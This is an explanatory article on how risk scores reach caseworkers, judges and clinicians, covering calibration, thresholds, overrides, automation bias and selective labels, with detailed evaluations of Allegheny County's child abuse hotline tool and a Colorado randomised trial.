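# Risk scores and frontline decisions: what happens when triage tools advise the people who decide

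## What a risk score is and how it reaches the person who decides

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a stated outcome is for one person or case, based on recorded data such as hospital visits, arrests, benefit claims or earlier calls to a hotline. Courts, hospitals, police forces, child protection agencies and employment offices use these scores for triage, which means deciding which cases should get attention first, because they usually have more cases than staff can look into. In most such systems, a person such as a nurse, judge or caseworker still makes the decision after seeing the score along with everything else in the file.

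In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that systems with good accuracy on their training data sometimes fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or employment once an agency adopts them. They propose treating a new score as a change in how an organisation works that takes effect through staff decisions. Even an accurate score changes nothing if staff ignore it, while a mediocre one may change a good deal, possibly for the worse, if they follow it closely.

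### From old records to a score

Developers start with past cases for which the agency recorded both the circumstances at the time and what happened later. They choose the event the model will forecast, called the predicted outcome, from those later events. The choice matters because agencies seldom record the harm that worries their staff. A child protection database, for example, records foster care placements and repeat calls but not whether a child was in danger. Developers chose placements and repeat calls as the outcomes for the tool at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Placement is partly the agency's own decision, so a model that predicts it forecasts what officials will do as well as what will happen to the child.

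Next the developers fit a model by adjusting the weights in a formula until its output matches what happened in the past cases as closely as possible. For a new case, the formula gives a probability, such as 0.14. Staff often never see that figure. Designers may convert it into a band (low, medium or high) or a rank. In Allegheny County, scores run from 1 to 20, and each score covers a twentieth of cases, ordered by predicted risk. Ranks are easy to misread. A score of 20 puts a family in the top 5% for predicted risk, but if the outcome is rare, most families with that score may never experience it.

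A useful model gives higher probabilities to people who go on to have the event than to people who do not. Calibration is a separate property, which is how well the probabilities match the actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, 10 in 100 of the patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019). A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. All the patients would then appear to be at low risk, but the standard measure of ranking would not change. The 2019 paper describes two models of heart disease risk that ranked British patients about equally well, although one overestimated risk. At the traditional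 treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

A threshold is the score above which something follows, such as an alert, a recommendation or a default. Where to set it depends on the benefit of acting on a true case, *B*, and the harm of acting on a false one, *H*. If *p* is the probability that a case is true, acting does more good than harm on average when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 10%. The 2024 paper works through this case for ovarian tumours, where surgeons choose between extensive and limited operations. A 10% threshold there means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each patient who needed one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations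 per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). They disagreed about how to weigh the two kinds of error, and a better model would not settle that disagreement.

Frontline services often set the threshold by the number of places they have instead. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* describes both approaches for flagging patients whose treatment is failing to control the virus. A "screening-first" threshold catches at least 95% of the true cases in the training data, however many other patients it flags. A "capacity-first" threshold flags only patients whose predicted risk would put them in the top 5%. When capacity alone sets the threshold, calibration hardly matters, because who gets a place depends only on how the cases are ranked.

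Staff need to know whether intervening would help, and even a well-calibrated risk score doesn't show this. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) stress that a risk score estimates only what will happen if nobody intervenes. Some defendants would commit a new offence if released without cash bail but not if bail were set, while others would offend either way. Both groups are high risk, but bail prevents offences only in the first. Similarly, a family at very high risk may gain less from a social worker's visit than a family at moderate risk.

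### What appears on the screen

The same estimate can reach staff in at least six forms, which leave them very different amounts to do.

| Form | What staff meet | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "17 out of 20" | Working out what the number means, how much it should count and what to do |
| Category | "High risk" | How much it should count and what to do; the designers have drawn the lines between bands |
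| Recommendation | A proposed action, such as "investigate" | Whether to accept the proposal |
| Default | An action that will follow unless someone changes it | Noticing an exception and making the effort to change it |
| Interrupting alert | A message that breaks into other work when a score crosses a threshold | Whether to respond, usually at once; cases under the threshold produce no message |
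| Reordered queue | A worklist sorted by score | The decision on each case, but not who waits longest |

Many tools mix these forms. According to Imai and colleagues, judges in a Utah trial received a printout with risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation on release. Some emergency departments show the triage nurse a recommended urgency level, which the nurse can change. When it launched in 2016, the Allegheny County tool displayed a score for most reports and set a default for the highest-scoring ones, which was to send them for investigation ("screen in"). Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one of these reports without an investigation ("screen out").

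An override is a staff decision that departs from a tool's recommendation or default. A bare number or a sorted queue includes no recommended or default decision on a case, so researchers have no overrides to count, although a clerk who works down a sorted queue is accepting the score without deciding to.

Where overrides do exist, something limits them, such as the need for a written reason or a supervisor's signature, or a shortage of places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who allocates scarce housing under a default that favours the most vulnerable household, and who has a fixed number of overrides for a set period. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose two days and one override remain. On half of all days the default is already right, and on the other half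 an override would bring 10 units of benefit on average. Tomorrow's expected gain is then 5, so the caseworker should use the override today only for a gain of 5 or more. Saving overrides makes sense when a few cases bring enormous gains, but if gains are all much alike, it is better to use them early. Records of homelessness services in St. Louis fit the general idea. Overrides towards a type of housing became more frequent when places in it had just come free, and they peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing patterns could explain the calendar effect. A high override rate may therefore reflect spare capacity as much as a low opinion of the tool.

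### Discretion, over-reliance and distrust

People who receive risk scores often already do a great deal of rough sorting in their jobs. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because they apply general rules to single cases with substantial discretion. Their jobs call for attention to the individual, but huge caseloads, vague goals and thin resources push them towards rationing, rubber-stamping and routine. This matters for any comparison with a score, because workers without one seldom deliberate patiently over each file.

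Software moves some of this discretion to the people who design the system, because whoever picks a threshold partly decides every later case. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes how an official can soften a rule for one family, but once the rule is in the system, only a redesign can soften it. The argument for leaving the final decision to staff rests largely on their private information, meaning what they know about a case that is missing from the model's data. For example, a hotline worker may hear how frightened the caller is or learn that a grandmother moved in last week.

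Staff who have the final say can still follow a tool's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert came. It cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Doubt does not always prevent these errors. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

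The opposite failure is to reject good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the tool is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

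How often either failure occurs depends on the setting. Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public servants who work with such tools and found that most combined the output with their own judgement, while few simply deferred to it. These findings are self-reported, though, and someone who defers out of habit may not notice it.

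A worker can believe a score and still reasonably decide against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one of the things a hotline worker has to consider, along with recent investigations, available resources and the content of the call. A score can also change how people weigh risk against everything else. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 2,140 lay participants who made simulated decisions on pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk assessment made their predictions more accurate. It also made the loan group more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they granted 8.3% less aid. Officials may react differently from people recruited online, but the result gives reason to doubt that a better estimate of risk necessarily leads to a better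 decision.

### One hundred reports

A hypothetical hotline shows how little the rate of agreement reveals. The hotline receives 100 reports, each about one child. Twenty of the children are at real risk, though nobody can yet tell which, and the agency has staff for 30 visits. A tool scores the reports and recommends visiting the 30 with the highest scores, which include 12 of the 20 children at risk. Thirty visits chosen at random would reach about 6 of them, so the score is useful, but it still misses 8.

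If a tool recommends visits for 30 of 100 reports, and those visits would reach 12 children at risk, the effect of staff changes depends on which cases they swap. Staff might drop 10 of the 30 cases and add 10 others. If the dropped cases include 2 children at risk and the added ones include 4, the visits reach 14 children. If the dropped cases include 5 and the added ones include 2, the visits reach 9. The adherence rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation, is the same in both versions. It is 67% when counted over the 30 recommended visits, because staff made 20 of them. It is 80% when counted over all 100 reports, because the tool and the staff also agreed on the 60 reports that neither picked for a visit.

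Staff's changes help only if the added cases include more children at risk than the dropped ones, which is hard to achieve. Ten cases dropped at random from the top 30 would include 4 children at risk on average, and ten added at random from the other 70 would include about 1, leaving a total of roughly 9. In the worse version, staff did no better than if they had swapped cases at random. In the better version, they must have had information the model lacked, or read the files with more care than the model's formula allows.

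### Staff alone, tool alone, both together

An evaluation of such a tool needs three figures: how well staff decide alone, how well the tool would do alone, and how well staff decide with the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) build their method around these comparisons in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. If the hotline's staff would have reached 10 of the children at risk without the score, then the 14 they reached with it beats both their own 10 and the tool's 12. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that person and tool together decide better than either would alone. A result of 11 would be better than staff alone but worse than following the tool, and a result of 9 would be worse than either. The figure for staff alone has to reflect what the agency would really do without the tool, which, as Liu and colleagues note, may be to apply a set of manual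 priority rules.

In practice, nobody would know the 20 from the invented example, because outcomes are selectively observed, meaning agencies record them only for some decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail: when a judge refuses it, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. At a child maltreatment hotline, outcomes are instead missing when staff decide not to act, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats the outcome as visible only for reports that staff screened in.

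The gap affects the model as well as its evaluation. A model trained on screened-in reports estimates how likely harm is among cases that a person already thought worth investigating, not among all reports. Missing outcomes are even harder to estimate when the decision maker has information that the files omit. If a judge releases one of two defendants with identical files because of such information, the released defendant's behavior is a poor guide to what the other would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the combination of missing outcomes and private information as a central obstacle to finding out whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions.

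In the better version of the hotline, visits find 14 children at risk, 10 among the cases that the tool recommended and 4 among those that staff added. Nobody visited the 10 cases that staff dropped, which could have included anywhere from 0 to 10 children at risk. The tool alone would therefore have found between 10 and 20, so the agency cannot tell from the visits whether the staff's changes helped.

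Randomisation solves part of this problem. In the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues use, cases are randomly assigned to have the tool's advice shown to the decision-maker or withheld. The person whom the decision concerns does not know whether the advice was shown, so it can affect outcomes only through the decision. If two large, equal groups of reports were randomised this way, the number of children at risk, *N*, would be about the same in both. If visits found 140 of these children in the group with scores and 100 in the group without, staff would have missed *N* − 140 and *N* − 100. *N* is unknown, but it cancels when the two are compared, so staff with scores missed about 40 fewer children. The method gives only a range for how the tool would perform alone, because in both groups staff made the decisions rather than simply following the tool's recommendations.

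Randomising case by case has its own weakness, because a worker who has seen scores all morning may judge an unscored case differently in the afternoon, so the unscored cases are no longer a clean comparison. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They recommend randomising the dates on which each worker gains and loses access to it. This would separate workers' first reactions from their settled habits and show how well they decide after losing the tool.

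## Allegheny County: a score at the child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, began using its hotline tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls it the first automated predictive risk model in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county, which matters when weighing their findings.

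Before 2016 the hotline had no assessment tool. Screeners, the staff who handle incoming reports, could see county records on each family but had little guidance on how to use them. The county could not check whether screeners had looked at the records. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) wanted screeners to miss fewer children in danger and send fewer investigators to families with little sign of maltreatment. It also wanted decisions to depend less on who handled the report.

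### One call, from the phone to the supervisor

Suppose a teacher phones to say that a nine-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and that his mother often leaves his four-year-old brother alone. State staff first classify the report. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. For most other reports, which largely concern neglect, the county decides whether to investigate. The teacher's report would fall in this second group, which made up 85% of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. The score plays a part only in decisions about this group.

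A screener confirms the details with the teacher, checks them against official records and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The software then looks up each person in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child protection, the courts, the jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services, among others. From these records, the model calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the risk that a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The model has no field for race. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so if the four-year-old scores 16 and his brother 12, the screen shows 16.

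A score of 16 does not trigger a default decision. The screener weighs it with the allegation and the family's history, then recommends screening the report in or out, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they look mainly at the children's ages and the allegation. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

If the supervisor agrees to screen the report in, an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and must reach a conclusion within 60 days. The investigator may close the matter or open a case for services, and in severe cases a court may order the child's removal. Screeners almost never learn the outcome, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

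According to the county, investigators never see the score. This matters for every evaluation below because researchers judge the screeners' decisions by what investigators later did. If investigators knew the score, a high one could help bring about the outcome it predicted. The separation may have been less complete than the county describes. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, write that when the tool arrived the county also adopted a "one caseworker" model, in which the worker who screened in a report kept the case for investigation, and that staff who make screening visits to homes gained access to the score around 2018.

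### How the display changed

The first version used two models, one to estimate the chance of re-referral (another report about the same child) and one to estimate the chance of removal from home. The screen showed the higher score. If any child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the tool also flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in" and set the default to investigate. A 19 from the re-referral model alone did not trigger the flag, so two reports with the same score on the screen could have different defaults.

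The county replaced this version in late November 2018. It dropped the re-referral model because a high score from that model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. It also added birth records to the source data and removed public benefit records, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The new version introduced two "protocols", which replace the number on the screen with a label.

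| Period | Predicted outcome | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | A new report or removal from home | A number from 1 to 20, with a flag if a child's removal score is 18 or more | Screen in flagged reports |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Removal within two years | "High-risk protocol" for scores of 18 to 20 if the household includes a child under the age limit; "low-risk protocol" for scores up to 10 if all children are 12 or over; otherwise a number | Screen in high-risk protocol reports, screen out low-risk protocol reports |
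| Since October 2019 | Removal within two years | The same, but the low-risk protocol covers scores up to 12 if all children are 7 or over | The same |

When no protocol applies, the screener sees the score and its band, which is low for 1 to 9, medium for 10 to 14 and high for 15 to 20. Neither sets a default decision. When a protocol applies, the screener sees a label with a default action instead of a score to weigh, and so cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

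In an April 2024 review of research on such tools, Allegheny County DHS describes the rules in force and says the high-risk protocol requires a child younger than 16. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, and Rittenhouse and colleagues, put the age at 16 or under, so the sources differ on a household whose only child is 16. They also differ on the low-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that a screener can screen in a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval, while the county describes overriding either protocol's default as a matter for supervisors.

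In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use but gave no thresholds. The page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts court-ordered removal from home, which is a narrower outcome because many harmed children stay at home.

### Early doubts and early overrides

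In an early survey, 72% of screeners thought the tool's score occasionally seemed inaccurate. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm hired by the county, studied how the hotline adopted the tool. Most of the screeners' suggestions in the resulting report, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), were technical. One wanted the score to be more visible, and several said the system was slow and sometimes timed out. The report also recommended doing more to win over the tool's users.

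Staff also went against the tool fairly often. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they concurred with 61% of the default screen-ins, the reports that the tool most strongly marked for investigation, and closed the rest. According to the county's review, an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter. The two figures may cover different months and count different reports. Chouldechova and colleagues also had screeners rate the risk and the threat to safety in each case from 1 to 3, and multiplied the two ratings. Decisions followed this combined score more closely than they followed the AFST.

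An adherence rate of 61% could mean that staff were stubborn or that they were catching the tool's mistakes. Researchers could partly tell these explanations apart because many of the early scores were wrong.

### The glitch

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been giving the model wrong inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the fault as an accidental experiment in a 2020 paper, and the figures below come from a longer 2022 version. When the software queried the county's databases during a call, some queries wrongly returned zero for counts and yes-or-no indicators, including some about the family's past involvement with child protection. A smaller source of error was that people's roles in a case sometimes changed later, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

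Nobody could reproduce the fault, but the researchers could later calculate what each score should have been and compare it with the score shown to the screener. They did this for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those that staff had to investigate regardless of the score. As a baseline, they used 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the launch and calculated the scores the tool would have given.

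The displayed score was too low for 53% of the reports, too high for 24% and correct for 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% exceeded five points, but even a small error could matter near the threshold. By the correct scores, 2,849 reports should have carried the mandatory flag, but only 891 of them did. Another 41 carried it by mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the glitch affected only a small fraction of reports, which may be fair for large errors but not for missing flags.

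Screeners responded to the tool. They screened in 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The overall rate fell from 63% to 57%. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, which suggests that the tool, rather than a longer trend, caused the change.

The researchers then tested whether staff had followed the wrong scores by comparing reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for reports whose displayed scores were too low than for correctly scored ones. The odds would have been lower if screeners had simply followed the display. Reports whose correct score warranted a flag were investigated at the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

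That result looks too good, because screeners had no reason to treat a report as more serious for having an understated score. The fault probably didn't affect reports at random. It replaced real counts with zeros, so families with a long history were probably more exposed to it, and the researchers could partly predict the error from other facts about the case. They also found that, among the reports that staff screened in, those with understated scores had nearly three times the odds of ending in services for the family or a reopened case. These reports were more serious, and screeners had noticed because they could still see the correct records in the county's data system.

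The evidence on overstated scores is weaker. Screeners were slightly more likely to investigate these reports, but the investigations led to action about as often as others did, so the extra caution may have been right. The 41 reports flagged by mistake are a clearer test, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Staff screened in these reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, but with 41 cases, the difference in how often staff screened reports in did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance.

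Understated scores were also easier to correct than mistaken flags. To investigate a family with an understated score, a screener only had to recommend it, because nothing on the screen proposed closing the report. To close a report with a mistaken flag, the screener had to persuade a supervisor. The study gives good evidence that staff corrected understated scores, but little evidence on whether they corrected mistaken flags.

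According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, keeping full access to the raw records may have helped screeners notice errors, as may the fact that many had learned the job before there was a score. Their data could not show whether people hired later, who have never screened a report without the tool, would notice as much. The display also did not explain the score. If it had listed the inputs, a screener might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted the list and not opened the records.

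### What screeners told interviewers

Two studies in 2022 looked at how screeners used the score, and the county's review summarises one of them. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners, who said they used the details of an allegation to work out a causal story about the family. They then relied on the score or overruled it based on that story. The score leaves out what the caller says, so the screeners were adding information the score lacked. For example, a screener might discount a high score that rests on a parent's old jail record if the call concerns a missed medical appointment.

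The same interviews give reason to doubt that the corrections were always right. Even after training, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different entries to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. A person who doesn't know what a score includes can easily count the same fact twice, for instance by raising a family's priority because of earlier reports that had already raised the score.

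Some screeners also said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They thought the county gave little weight to their feedback. This account comes from the county, which runs the tool, but it includes plenty that is unflattering.

The other study, by Cheng and colleagues, compared actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without human supervision.

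### The two commissioned evaluations

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool's effects twice under contract with the county. In the first evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They compared trends before and after the launch, with 17 months of follow-up.

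Accuracy improved for screened-in reports, mainly those about white children, though Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the evaluation had limited power to detect effects. The county also opened more cases for white children, which narrowed the racial gap in open cases. Consistency was one of the county's main reasons for buying a model, but Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports no evidence of greater consistency among the 11 screeners who handled many reports in both periods.

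The 2023 evaluation covers the later version, with its two protocols. It compares about 31,000 records of children in discretionary reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 20,000 from after October 2019. After adjusting for risk category, age, race, earlier reports, the pandemic and other factors, it found that the overall probability of an investigation rose by just under 2 percentage points. The changes were much larger in some risk categories than in others.

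| Category under the later version | Screened in before any tool | Screened in after October 2019 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 33.0% | 25.5% | Screen out |
| Low | 33.6% | 29.0% | None |
| Medium | 44.6% | 40.8% | None |
| High | 52.8% | 51.6% | None |
| High-risk protocol | 55.8% | 77.2% | Screen in |

The rate rose by 21 points where the tool set a default to investigate, but barely changed in the next category down, where staff saw a high number but no default. The evaluation cannot prove that the default caused the difference, because children in the top category also have higher scores. Still, if the score worked purely as information, it should have had some effect on the category just below. Staff followed the protocols more often than in the early years. Before any adjustment, they screened in 82% of the children under the high-risk protocol, closing the reports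 on the rest, and about 19% of those under the low-risk protocol.

It is harder to say whether children were better off. The adjusted chance that a child would be removed from home within 180 days of an investigation fell from 8.0% to 5.3%. Removals also fell by a third after abuse reports, where the score has no role in the decision to investigate, so most of the drop probably had other causes. The share of investigations that led to services fell too, from 40% to 32%. One reason may be that in March 2019 the county stopped automatically opening a case for any investigation that reached its 60th day.

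The most encouraging result was for children whose reports staff closed. Their chance of being named within 180 days in a new report that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%, while the chance for children in abuse reports hardly changed. This suggests that staff were missing fewer serious cases, but the two groups are not closely comparable, because the county had investigated every abuse report and none of the closed ones.

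Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that three years separated their two study periods, that COVID-19 arrived in the middle of the second, and that the county changed several other policies over that time. They write that randomising reports was not possible, unlike in the Colorado trials of similar tools. They conclude that the tool and the policies around it together brought modest improvements, and that it is not possible to cleanly separate their effects.

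### Racial gaps

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model built on past records would worsen this disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the most detailed study of the question. They use 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019 to compare how the treatment of reports about Black and white children changed when the county introduced the tool. To make the scores comparable, they recalculated every score since 2013 with a later version of the model.

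Before the tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. After the launch, this gap shrank by 3.3 points, or about a third. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points and shrank by about half. The gap shrank most for scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 of 9.2 points. The researchers attribute much of the change to the high-risk protocol and its default, and warn that a tool without a default might not have the same effect.

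The design assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the launch. The authors found no consistent trend before the launch, but the gap was already smaller than usual in the quarter just before it. Over the following years the overall gap widened again, although the narrowing among the highest-risk reports lasted.

The findings on removal are less certain. With abuse reports as the comparison group, the gap between Black and white children in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Screeners do not decide on removals, so any effect must come from a change in which families the county investigated. Closed reports in which the child left home within six months became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for Black children. This suggests that the tool mostly helped the county find high-risk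 white children it had previously missed. A narrower gap therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated or lost a child.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. Their study with Rittenhouse is worth considering, but it is not an outside audit. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists an earlier draft of it among the "independent studies" that agree with the commissioned evaluation. The county's 2024 review also relies on that draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023), for its claims that the tool cut the screening gap by 83% for the highest-risk reports and the removal gap by 73%. In the published version, these figures are 65% and 48%, partly because it redefines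 the highest-risk group and now counts removals across all discretionary reports.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation also found that the adjusted racial gap in investigations narrowed. The adjusted probability of an investigation rose from 44.1% to 47.1% for white children and from 49.1% to 50.5% for Black children. The unadjusted gap widened, as the share of children whose reports led to an investigation rose from 42% to 43% for white children and from 49% to 57% for Black children. These results could both occur if staff treated children in the same risk category more alike while the county investigated more Black children overall, for example because more of them fell into the high-risk protocol. A July 2019 rule change that sent most new reports on families with open cases to a full investigation may also have contributed. Which figure matters more depends on whether the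 score measures danger equally well for both groups, and the evaluators point out that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in the racial gap in investigation rates during the tool's first 17 months. Screeners investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the launch, and 62% and 53% after it, a gap of 9 points in both periods. They overrode the tool at similar rates for both groups. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that human discretion kept the disparity down, because screeners considered more than the score. But the glitch affected the displayed scores, so some of the 15-point gap may be due to the glitch and not to the model.

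## Two child protection trials in which seeing a score changed outcomes

The Allegheny evaluators could not separate the tool's effects from those of other changes the county made around the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem because such changes affect families with and without a visible score alike. In two such trials, in Colorado and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, showing staff the score changed what happened to children. Staff seem to have used the score quite differently in the two places.

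### Team meetings in a Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied an unnamed county, one of the largest in Colorado. It is richer than the US average, and 92% of its residents are white. Three or four teams meet there each weekday morning to review the reports received since the last meeting. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. One member usually looks up records while another types notes into a shared document. The team must agree unanimously on whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30% of reports.

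Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped build the Allegheny tool, developed the county's model with colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Like the Allegheny model, it estimates the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. Staff could look up nearly all of the model's inputs, which do not include the new allegation.

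The team consults the score only after someone has read the whole allegation aloud. The screen lists each child's score and shows the highest in the household most prominently. A chart gives the chance of removal at each score, which is under 0.5% for a 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. In practice, teams seem to have discussed only the score.

The tool made no recommendation and, unlike Allegheny County's, set no default. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to look at the score. In training, staff worked through examples in which the score should not decide whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. It also rules out an investigation when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is high.

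Software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden when it first came up in the trial, and the household kept that assignment for any later reports. When the scores were hidden, the team looked up the report as usual and wrote "No Score" in its notes, so both groups went through the same steps. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020, and the analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score for 73% of the children whose scores they could see. The rate of use was probably higher, since some teams may have looked at scores without noting them.

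The randomisation had faults. In the first months, the software overwrote some assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. The attempted repair made larger sibling groups more likely to have their scores shown if the records listed no mother, so the researchers adjusted for the number of siblings. The repair also moved 80 children from the hidden group to the shown group partway through. Even so, the two groups looked alike on the characteristics they could check, and the main result held in their tests of the problem.

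### Fewer hospital visits

Child protection files record little of the harm itself, so Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research associates with maltreatment: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits involving drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and diagnoses of maltreatment. They left out the first 30 days after each report because contact with child protection can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

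Injury admissions were 21% lower when teams could see the score, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166 when they could not. The overall share of reports that teams investigated did not change. The injury result is uncertain on its own. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, and the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

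The other five measures also fell. An index that averages all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a gap about nine times the size of the effect.

A small number of children probably account for much of the improvement. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 15 per 1,000 to 6 per 1,000, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures before the trial, but not the index or the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, though the evidence was weaker for a simple count of relevant visits. Diagnoses of maltreatment, the most direct measure, fell by 16%, but they are so rare that a change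 of this size could easily be due to chance.

Total hospital visits did not change significantly, so the improvement probably does not reflect families avoiding hospitals. For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team looked, and these children fared about the same as those in the hidden group. This suggests that the gain came from seeing a score rather than from being in the trial.

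Grimon and Mills also checked whether experience with scored cases had changed how the same staff handled unscored ones. They split the sample into quarters by date and found similar effects in the first three but none in the last, perhaps because few months of hospital records remained to follow those children. They found no sign that unscored children did worse on days when teams saw many scores, though both tests are imprecise.

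### Effects by race and income

When teams could not see the score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families that received food stamps had higher values on the harm index. Access to the score seems to have helped all four groups more than it helped other children. The estimated gaps shrank by about 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how their statistical software handled the comparison.

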